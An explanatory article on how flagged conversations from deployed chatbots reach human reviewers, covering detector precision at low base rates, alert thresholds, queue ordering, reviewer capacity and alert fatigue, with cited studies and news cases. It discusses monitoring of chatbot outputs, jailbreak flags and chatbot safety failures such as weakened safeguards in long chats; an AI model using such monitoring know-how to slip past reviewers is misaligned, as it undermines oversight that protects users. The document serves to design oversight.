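# Human review of flagged conversations from deployed AI chatbots: interfaces, sampling and reviewer wellbeing

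## How flagged chatbot conversations reach a human reviewer

Companies, schools and clinics that run chatbots keep logs of the conversations. A small share of these logs contain something that someone should act on, such as a user writing about ending their life, a user planning an attack or a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice. Operators of busy services can't read every conversation, so they use automated detectors to screen them and flag some for attention. A detector may be a word list, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or a large language model with written instructions. Human reviewers then read some of the flagged conversations and record a decision about what to do.

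### From log to record

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of the steps by which a ChatGPT conversation reaches a human reviewer. Detectors scan what users write and their account activity. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists user reports and outside notices as sources of flags.

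A flagged conversation then waits in a queue, the ordered list from which reviewers take their work. OpenAI's April post passes over this stage, which is a pity, because a conversation at the bottom of a long queue is for the time being no better off than one that no detector flagged. (The team that reads ChatGPT's flags is tiny and cannot keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.)

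When the conversation reaches the front of the queue, a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses people here because detectors can pick up a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. People mention violence to ChatGPT when they discuss fiction, history or politics, or when they are angry, and their words may be much the same as those of someone who intends to commit it. The reviewer can find that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence, pass the case on for closer human review, mark it as low priority, or dismiss it. A conversation counts as a confirmed problem once a reviewer has read it and judged that it needs action.

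OpenAI's response depends on severity. For a serious breach, it closes the account and any others it finds belonging to the same person, though the user can appeal. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm are escalated, meaning passed to someone with more expertise or authority, for a deeper investigation. Staff then assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. A case can meet its criteria even if the user never states a target, a weapon or a date.

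In a Florida case from May 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month, and described how he would wait for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Palm Beach Post, OpenAI's automatic system flagged the conversations and passed them to human reviewers, and the company reported them. The FBI forwarded the logs to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared them with screenshots of messages the man had sent to the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. Reporters mostly hear of flags that were right, or of cases like the one in The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), where staff had read a flagged account months before its owner killed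 eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The last stage is recording the review. A useful record includes the conversation as the reviewer saw it, the detector that flagged it, the decision, the reason and the name of the person who decided. Other people may have to rely on this record later. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his son. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and argues that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer may be wrong about what they received, but one side of a conversation is weak evidence of what someone meant.

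Records are also the only way to find out how well a review process works, and OpenAI has published little about how well its own works. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not give the number of conversations behind that figure, the countries involved or the arrests that followed. Its first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, but the company has not committed to particular metrics. OpenAI has also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, which means a flag can affect a user before any reviewer has seen it.

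### Finding people in danger, misuse and faults in the chatbot

Operators read flagged conversations for three different purposes, and the purpose settles who should be reading and how fast.

Review must be fast when the aim is to find people in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert. When a detector picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert their contact. A small team of specially trained people then reads the case and must approve any alert before it is sent. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under one hour. The alert contains only the general reason and a suggestion to check in, with no chat text.

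Most flags of this kind will not need urgent action, even when clinicians review them. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot trial in which 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found that no participant met the threshold for a phone call. Because the trial excluded higher-risk users and used a deliberately sensitive detector, the result is better evidence about reviewer workload than about danger to users.

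Misuse cases need investigators, who often examine an account or a cluster of accounts. A single conversation may only be their starting point. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and ended with bans on a group of accounts promoting a supposed think tank. A delay of an hour hardly matters in a case like that. Some kinds of misuse are always reported to the same organization. OpenAI, for example, reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that forwards reports to the police.

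Threats against other people fall under both headings, since the user is breaking the rules and somebody else is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that such conversations go through "specialized pipelines" to a small team that can ban accounts. It also said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Two conversations that a detector rates as equally alarming can therefore need different reviewers and lead to different actions.

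The third purpose is to find faults in the chatbot, which requires reviewers who know the subject, and they are scarce. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, studied the first 129 days of a public information service in Germany. A language model sorted all 2,035 conversations by the quality of the answers. Experts examined 45 in detail and confirmed five critical events, including missed emergencies and wrong medical advice. A check of 100 conversations that the model had rated good found four more. Large companies also do this kind of review. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies in real chats.

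The Parkinson's study also shows that a review schedule suited to improving a chatbot can be too slow for responding to a crisis. The team ran its detector once, after the 129 days were over, and reviewed the flags in the following weeks. In one of the critical events, a user had written explicitly of suicide and had not received the intended emergency response. By the time anyone read the conversation, the team could do nothing for that person. They also had no way to contact the user, because the service was anonymous. Lange and colleagues reconsidered anonymity but kept it because it makes it easier for people to raise stigmatised concerns. They did revise the crisis protocol straight away.

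### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and 10 of them, or 0.01%, contain a real problem. This share is the base rate. The service's detector scores each conversation and flags those that score above a threshold. At the current threshold, it flags nine of the ten real problems, so its recall, the share of real problems it flags, is 90%. It also flags 1% of harmless conversations, which is its false positive rate.

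That sounds like a good detector. There are 99,990 harmless conversations, though, and 1% of them comes to about 1,000.

| | Real problem | No real problem | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The detector's precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain a real problem, is 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%. Reviewers will therefore read about 112 conversations for each real problem they find. At three minutes per conversation, which is a guess and optimistic for long chats, reading the day's flags would take about 50 hours. The detector still greatly narrows the search, since a conversation picked at random would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a problem. It missed the tenth problem, which is among the 98,991 unflagged conversations that reviewers have no particular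 reason to open.

With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When problems are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In this example, with recall still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or nine false flags a day, for half the flags to be right. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it also misses real problems with middling scores.

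The example's base rate is realistic for a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The rates are higher when counted by user. An estimated 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Any quoted base rate therefore needs a unit, such as messages or weekly users. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods change.

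In a specialised service the sums come out very differently. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, made by the company that employs most of them. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the detector's verdicts, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six, a base rate of 1%. The detector, a language model, had flagged all six and five others. Its false positive rate was 0.8%, close to the one in the example, yet its precision was 54.5%, some sixty times higher. Put the same detector to work on the example service and its precision would drop to about 1.2%. (Six cases is a thin basis for the recall figure; the confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.)

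Precision also depends on what the reviewers are looking for. In a larger audit, Stamatis and colleagues ran the language model over 20,000 conversations and sent clinicians the 344 flagged ones that the app's own safety classifier had missed. Clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in 80 of them. The chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources in only three. Nearly a quarter of the conversations sent for review were therefore relevant to a team looking for people in distress, but a team looking for faults in the chatbot would have read more than a hundred for each one it found.

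In the audit, the language model read every conversation four times, and one flag was enough for a conversation to count as flagged. At that threshold, it flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. Requiring three flags would have reduced the number to 258.

### How a private chat differs from a public post

Most of what is known about reviewing user content comes from social media, where the typical item is a short post or an image that a moderator can take in at a glance. A chat may run to hundreds of messages, and no single message may contain what matters. In its April post, OpenAI says that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. To deal with this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short notes, written by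 a model, about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT consults them in later conversations.

One Ash user explained to the chatbot a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk, with red meaning "about to do it". The user's later messages contained only the symbols, and the safety classifier did not flag them. A reviewer who opened the log at those later messages would also have lacked the explanation of the code.

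People who see a public post can report it if it alarms them, but a private chat usually has only the user, who may be the least likely person to report it. Review of chats therefore depends far more on the detector's recall. Reading private chats also has a drawback that reading public posts does not. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a project to give teachers a view of students' chats, where one worry was that students who felt watched would stop asking candid questions. The designers chose to show summaries of each session by default and withhold the raw text.

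Unlike a social network moderator, who judges users, a reviewer of chatbot conversations must also judge the operator's own product, which produces half the text and may be at fault. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows long, so the model might point a user to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer it should not many messages later. A reviewer who looks only for violations by the user will miss this. A reviewer paid by the operator may also have reasons to be lenient towards the chatbot. Lange and colleagues, whose team included the system's developer, left all rulings on critical events to clinicians with no commercial, financial or governance tie to the developer or to the foundation that commissioned it.

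### Where the evidence comes from

Direct research on this kind of review is scarce. Lange and colleagues screened about 3,700 records in two medical databases and found no earlier study that prospectively monitored the conversations of a public, unsupervised medical chatbot for safety. Experiments that vary how a log appears on the reviewer's screen and measure what reviewers catch are even rarer. When researchers show experts chat logs, they generally want to evaluate the chatbot. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), four mental health professionals each reviewed 24 logs, thinking aloud over several hour-long video calls. The study reports on the quality of the therapy and did not examine whether a different layout would have helped them notice more.

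Much of the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Content moderation has the longest experience with disturbing material and with keeping large teams consistent, though mostly on short public items. Security monitoring, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions, also produces many false alarms, but its alerts mostly concern machines rather than people in distress. Medicine has the best-controlled experiments on how people search for rare cases, but a radiologist's miss is often discovered later, whereas a chat reviewer may never learn what happened to the user. School monitoring, in which software scans pupils' documents and messages and staff follow up the flags, is probably the closest comparison, because the writing is private, the writers are identifiable, and the few people who must decide how to respond have other jobs.

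## Setting alert thresholds and ordering the queue

The example service handles 100,000 conversations a day. Its detector flags 1,009 of them, and nine of those contain a real problem. Reviewers may miss some of the nine if they can't read every flagged conversation, so an operator should work out how many they can read in a day before adjusting the detector.

### Start from capacity

Suppose the service employs three reviewers. Each reads for five hours a day, which leaves time for breaks and meetings, and spends four minutes on a case (one more than in the earlier estimate, to allow for recording the decision). Together they can handle

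$$\frac{3 \times 5 \times 60}{4} = 225 \text{ cases a day.}$$

The other 784 flags go into a backlog, which grows by 784 every day. If the reviewers always take the oldest case, on day 30 they are reading conversations from day 7, and 23,520 cases are unread by that evening. They find about two real problems a day, because they read 22% of the flags and the order of arrival is unrelated to which flags are right.

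If the operator raises the threshold so that recall falls to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.2%, the detector flags about 207 conversations a day, 200 harmless and seven with real problems, and the team can read them all. The reviewers now find seven real problems a day instead of two, although the detector misses three instead of one. Finding those three requires sampling conversations that the detector did not flag.

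| Threshold | Reading order | Cases read a day | Real problems among them | Age of cases read on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (1,009 flags) | Oldest first | 225 | 2 | 23 days |
| Low (1,009 flags) | Newest first | 225 | 2 | A day or less |
| Low (1,009 flags) | Highest score first | 225 | 7 | A day or less |
| High (207 flags) | Oldest first | 207 | 7 | A day or less |

Raising the threshold and sorting the queue by score lead reviewers to read nearly the same conversations. A team that reads the 225 highest-scoring flags covers the 207 that the stricter threshold would have produced, plus the next 18. But with the low threshold, the service also accumulates 784 conversations a day that its detector flagged and nobody opened.

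The stricter setting leaves the full team room for only 18 extra cases a day. If one reviewer is ill for a day, capacity drops to 150 and 57 cases are left over, which the full team then takes four days to clear. Even with everyone at work, chance alone would push the number of flags above 225 on about one day in ten, and real traffic varies more than that. Cases can also wait overnight, because three reviewers reading one after another cover only 15 hours out of 24. A case that arrives just after the last shift waits nine hours. An operator that wants to answer within an hour, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, needs someone on duty at all times, however few flags there are.

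### A small team at a very large service

The very small team that reviews flagged ChatGPT conversations appears to have the backlog problem on a much larger scale. According to the Pulitzer Center's investigation, the team has to go through millions of messages and reaches the most disturbing conversations too late to help.

Keeping the team small is partly a privacy decision. In a statement opposing the New York Times's demands for user data, OpenAI described a long-term plan to encrypt chats so that even its own staff cannot read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, could reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Fewer strangers would read private conversations under this plan. But a small team can only keep up if the thresholds are high, and it would then miss users in danger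 whose messages score in the middle.

Hiring alone would not close a gap of this size. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for explicit suicidal planning or intent to 900 million weekly users, which gives about 1.35 million people a week. Reading one conversation per person, at four minutes each, would take 90,000 hours. That would occupy 3,600 reviewers reading five hours a day, five days a week, not counting false alarms. OpenAI instead trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain, and keeps human reading for a much narrower set of cases. For a service that large, the threshold for human review mostly determines who gets a human response in addition to the automatic one.

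### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

Capacity limits how many flags a team can read. But to decide whether the team is big enough and which harms deserve its time, the operator has to weigh the damage from missing a real problem against the burden of reading a harmless conversation.

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation contains a real problem, *M* the cost of missing one, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the conversation unflagged has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, if we ignore the few minutes spent on a real problem, which are trivial next to *M*. Flagging is the better choice when

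$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

If missing a real case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any conversation with more than about a 2% chance of being a real case. If it is 2,000 times as bad, the cutoff falls to 0.05%.

In the example, moving from the strict threshold back to the loose one adds 802 flags, of which two are real. The loose threshold is therefore worth having only if missing a real case is worse than 400 false alarms. This decision depends on the precision of the extra flags, which is 0.25%. It is easy to use the precision of the whole queue at the loose threshold by mistake, which is 0.9%.

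The same comparison may be easier to discuss in a budget meeting if it is made in hours. Reading 802 extra flags takes 53 hours and about eleven more reviewers, so finding each additional real problem takes about 27 hours. At $40 an hour, which is a guess, that costs a little over $1,000. Most people would pay that to reach someone who is about to end their life, but few would pay it to find one more case of a chatbot being rude. A single threshold for "harmful content" would be wrong for at least one of these, so each kind of harm needs its own score and threshold.

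If the team has no spare time and the operator can't hire, a false alarm should be measured by what the reviewer would otherwise have found in those four minutes, not by wages. An average flag from the strict queue has a 3.4% chance of being real, while one of the extra flags has a 0.25% chance. Reviewing an extra flag instead of one from the strict queue makes sense only when the harm it might reveal is at least 14 times as severe.

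*F* should also include the loss of privacy when a stranger reads a private conversation for no good reason, and the drop in reviewers' attention after a stream of false alarms. It should not include the harm from an unjustified account ban or police visit, because that follows from the reviewer's decision rather than the flag. An operator can set a lower threshold for reading a conversation than for acting on it.

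This method needs probabilities, but a detector's scores usually aren't probabilities. A score of 0.8 may correspond to a 3% chance of a real problem. To convert scores to probabilities, the operator can group past flags into bands by score and calculate the share of each band that reviewers confirmed. If they confirmed 12 of 400 flags in a band, the estimate is 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 5%. For rare harms, the counts will be smaller and the ranges wider. The operator has to repeat the calculation whenever the detector changes.

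### Precision on real chats

Precision can vary greatly between kinds of flag, even within one detector. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations for users who insult, threaten or manipulate chatbots. The conversations took place in 2023 with 25 models, mostly on a site for comparing chatbots. The two detectors were a word list with eight categories and OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose outputs came with the data.

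A language model then judged a sample of the messages that the word list had flagged. It judged 82.4% of flags correct for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules), 49.3% for threats, 30.0% for insults, 16.5% for aggressive demands and 11.5% for profanity. Profanity accounted for more than a third of all flagged messages, so an operator using this list could shorten its queue considerably by dropping that category and would lose few correct flags.

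Zeng and colleagues examined 223 messages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for harassment or hate and the word list had not flagged at all. Only 18 of them (8.1%) were aimed at the chatbot. Most of the others asked it to produce toxic content, such as racist jokes. Those flags are false positives for someone studying abuse of chatbots, but many would be correct for a team trying to stop people from generating hate speech. The 8.1% is therefore a narrower measure than the classifier's overall precision.

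The classifier flagged 16,484 messages for harassment or hate, and the other detector also flagged 3,240 of them. Among the messages with both flags, the share aimed at the chatbot rose to 35.0%. On these figures, a team that read only those messages would do a fifth of the reading and find about half of the abuse that the classifier had picked up. Whether that is acceptable depends again on how much harm a missed message could do.

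At least one of the detectors flagged something in 6.82% of conversations. On the example service that would be 6,820 conversations a day, thirty times what the team can read. However, people on a comparison site were often trying to provoke the models, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed chatbots. The judge also saw single messages without the surrounding conversation, which a reviewer would normally have, although one of the researchers relabelled 107 items by hand and mostly agreed with it. The precision figures cover low-stakes behaviour such as swearing at a chatbot, so they are weak evidence about detectors for suicide or violence, but they are a good reason to measure each category separately.

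### Putting the queue in order

Even when a team can review every case in the queue, the order matters because some cases can't wait a few hours. No experiment has compared ordering rules for chatbot review, so the rules here are based on arithmetic and how queues behave in general.

The system should merge each user's flags into one case before ranking the queue. If a user sets off twelve flags in one night, reviewing them separately would take 48 minutes and might put the same person in front of three different reviewers. Merging them also lets the reviewer see a pattern. If each flag had an independent 10% chance of being right, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of the twelve was. But if all twelve come from the same horror story, the chance is still about 10%. A cautious rule is to use the highest single score as the case's probability and show the reviewer the number of flags.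 A new flag on a user whose earlier case is closed should reopen that case, or the merging will hide someone who is getting worse.

The queue can also group identical texts from different users. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of an earlier one, and the 6,403 jailbreak flags contained only 2,199 distinct texts. A reviewer who has judged one copy doesn't need to interpret the wording again, but the chatbot's reply and the user's next request may still differ between conversations.

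The operator next multiplies the probability that a case is real by the severity of the harm to get the expected harm, then divides that by the time left in which someone could still help. The result is a rough measure of how much expected harm each hour of delay adds. The numbers in this table are invented, and severity is on a scale where one person's death counts as 100.

| Case | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Hours left to help | Expected harm per hour |
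| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User writes of ending their life tonight | 20% | 100 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| User describes an attack on several people in about two weeks | 10% | 300 | 30 | 300 | 0.1 |
| Chatbot has told a patient to take too much of a medicine | 60% | 20 | 12 | 24 | 0.5 |
| User pastes a well-known jailbreak | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 160 | 0.01 |

Sorting the queue by a well-calibrated detector score means sorting by probability alone, which would put the jailbreak first and the suicidal user third. Sorting by expected harm puts the attack first. Sorting by the last column puts the suicidal user first, followed by the patient, the attack and the jailbreak.

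Queueing theory has a similar rule, called the cμ rule, which also accounts for how long each case takes. If two cases are equally urgent, the quicker one goes first so that the other has a shorter wait. This works well when long and short cases are equally likely to be serious, but in chat review they may not be. Some of the worst conversations run to hundreds of messages, and the rule would push them back in the queue.

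The ranking also needs a limit on waiting. As the date of the attack approaches, the expected harm from each hour of delay rises, but the case would overtake a new one like the patient's only when 60 hours were left, after ten days in the queue. That is far too long, given that both the 10% and the date are guesses. So the operator should set a maximum wait for each level of severity, for example one hour for danger to life and a week for jailbreaks, and move any case that reaches its limit to the front. A suicidal user's case should also stay at the front after the estimated two hours have passed, because the person may still be in danger.

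A maximum wait keeps minor cases from waiting indefinitely behind serious ones, provided the team has enough capacity overall. But if a team receives 1,009 flags a day and reads only 225, many old jailbreak cases will reach the maximum wait and delay the review of new emergencies. The operator then has to raise the alert threshold, hire more reviewers, or let minor cases lapse after a fixed time. The operator should record lapsed cases as unread, because recording them as harmless would make the detector look less accurate, and the service safer, than the evidence supports.

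A first-in-first-out queue is simpler and easier to audit than a ranked one, treats users alike, and doesn't depend on the quality of the detector's scores. If reviewers clear the queue every hour, the order hardly matters. First-in-first-out fails when cases wait longer than the most urgent ones safely can, which happens every night at a service that reads flags only in office hours.

### Measuring a ranking by review budget

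The obvious way to compare two rankings is to fix the number of cases people can read, then count the real problems each ranking places among those cases. Wang (2026) did this in *Confidently Wrong* for errors by language models answering questions about company accounts. The answers were numerical, so a program could mark them.

For one ranking, Wang showed the model its answer and asked whether it was true or false. Another used a probe, a simple classifier run on the model's internal activations as it writes. The table gives the share of all wrong answers that fell within the review budget. Picking answers at random would catch 10%, 20% and 30% of them.

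| Model | Ranking | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-assessment | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 27% | 45% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-assessment | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Self-assessment | 18% | 32% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Probe | 26% | 44% | 58% |

At the 20% budget, the probe's gain was 7.5 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 3.4 to 11.6) and 12.0 for Gemma (7.6 to 16.6), but it made little difference for Llama. A better ranking can therefore help reviewers find noticeably more errors for the same amount of reading, though not with every model.

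We can't infer from these gains how much a better ranking would help in chat safety. The three models got 30% to 40% of the questions wrong, so errors were common, and even a perfect ranking could have caught only two-thirds of Qwen's errors on a 20% review budget. On the example service, a perfect ranking would put all ten real problems in the first ten places. A 10% budget there would mean reading 10,000 conversations a day, but the team can read only about 0.2%, and performance at 10% is a poor guide to performance that close to the top of the list. Wang's test also used single questions instead of conversations. It involved no human reviewers and counted every error within the budget as caught, but a real reviewer would miss some.

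Two less prominent results may be more useful to a chat operator: a probe trained on one set of financial questions did worse on another set, and it usually did worse there than the simpler signals. If a ranking doesn't carry over between two sets of questions about company accounts, a school should not assume that one built on adults' chats will work for its pupils.

The overall figures also did not show a weakness on confident errors, the wrong answers that the model repeated every time Wang asked the question again. With a 20% budget, ranking by self-assessment caught 36% of all Llama's errors but only 7% of the confident ones, compared with 26% of the confident ones for the probe. Wang also tried dividing the budget between the probe and signals from the model's output. For Llama, this caught fewer confident errors than the probe alone because 80% of the budget went to the output signals.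 A chat detector that responds to emotional language could similarly miss users who describe a plan calmly, and a good overall score would not show this.

An operator can run the same kind of test on its own records. Using a few months of cases that reviewers have already decided, it ranks each day's cases by the old rule and by the new one, then counts the confirmed problems of each kind in each top 225. The comparison is fair only if reviewers also read some randomly chosen cases from the bottom of the queue. Otherwise, the only confirmed problems will be ones the old rule ranked high, and the old rule will look better than it is.

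## Alert fatigue and missed rare cases

Putting a flagged conversation near the front of the queue only helps if the reviewer recognises the problem in it. The figures for the example service hold only if reviewers recognise every real problem they read. At the stricter threshold, the team reads 207 flags a day, of which seven are real problems. If reviewers missed 30% of these, as radiologists have done with rare cancers, they would find about five of the seven.

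Managers often attribute missed cases to alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false or repeated. The term is loose, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the false positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody records a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Operators can calculate the share of undecided alerts from their logs, but they need cases with known answers to measure accuracy.

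These numbers can have four causes. Reviewers may get more flags than they can read, most of the flags may be false, the same flag may keep coming back, or the problem that matters may be so rare that reviewers no longer expect it. Raising the flagging threshold reduces an overloaded team's work but does little to help a reviewer recognize a planned attack when they see only one a year.

### Too many alerts and too many false ones

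For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that one in 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200, so precision can differ 25-fold between people doing much the same job.

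The 99% in the title comes from a lead analyst, who added that "we still have to look at them". But the interviewers asked what analysts meant by a false positive and found that most of these alarms were benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects something that happens to be harmless. For example, a tool may report every outdated copy of Java at a company that knows about them and keeps them for business reasons.

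Chat detectors have benign triggers too. A novelist's suicide scene is about suicide, and retraining the detector to ignore it could make it miss users who are actually suicidal. Giving the reviewer context, such as a note that the account has been drafting the same novel for weeks, would be safer. Reviewers should therefore be able to choose between two reasons for dismissing a flag, one for text that was wrongly flagged and one for a correct detection that needs no action.

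These interviews are better evidence about what analysts experience than about what they miss. Senior managers helped choose the participants, and nobody measured accuracy. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study in which analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem. Most evidence from hospitals suggests that alerts do cause problems. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes British research in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) counted 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored the alarms or switched them off.

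Asking staff whether they feel fatigued can give misleading answers. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that alerts at their hospital caused no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. Chatbot operators should therefore look at how reviewers handle flags as well as asking how they feel about them.

Overloaded analysts develop shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues list suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules, skimming by severity and trusting the tool's severity score too much. Even alerts labelled severe can go unanswered. In 2013, a new $1.6 million malware detector at the American retailer Target raised a high-risk alarm about the program that was stealing customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest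 that the staff may have been sceptical of the tool, but this is a guess about a single case.

### School alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Gaggle, a program that scans what pupils write and store on school accounts, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis of the district's records reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

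That is about four alerts a day, and more than a third of them were justified. Lawrence had few alerts and excellent precision by the standards of chat monitoring, since the example service's detector has a precision of 0.9% at its low threshold. The false alarms still did harm because of how the software and the school responded to them. Gaggle flagged photographs from one class as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' Google Drives. The school called the students to the principal's office, where some used their own backups to show that the alarm was false. Another student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

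The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Exempting homework would have removed about a quarter of the false alarms, but a pupil may well disclose something serious in an essay. Sending homework flags to a slower queue would be safer than exempting them. Officials have said the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A group of students has sued the district over the surveillance. The alert records don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed, because they contain only what it flagged.

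### The same alert again

Hospital and clinic software records every reminder and the clinician's response, which provides useful data on repetition. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. For a typical clinician, 26% of these reminders repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

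Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance (95% interval 18% to 40%). Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients clinicians saw made no difference, so the problem seems to be the number of prompts they face at once.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert over time. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder that probably became less relevant as patients got the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and in a trial they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

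These results show how often clinicians accepted reminders, not whether their decisions were correct. For example, a doctor who dismisses a repeated reminder may know that the patient has already refused the vaccine. The study was also observational, so some other difference among the clinicians who received many repeated reminders could explain their lower acceptance.

Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeat reminders when they had overridden the first one, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Similarly, a reviewer who dismissed a user's flagged message as a dark joke may dismiss that user's next flag for the same reason, even if the user is no longer joking. When the system reopens a case, it should show what has changed since the last decision. Giving the case to a different reviewer might also help, though nobody seems to have tested this on chat logs.

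### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they lowered the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

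Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

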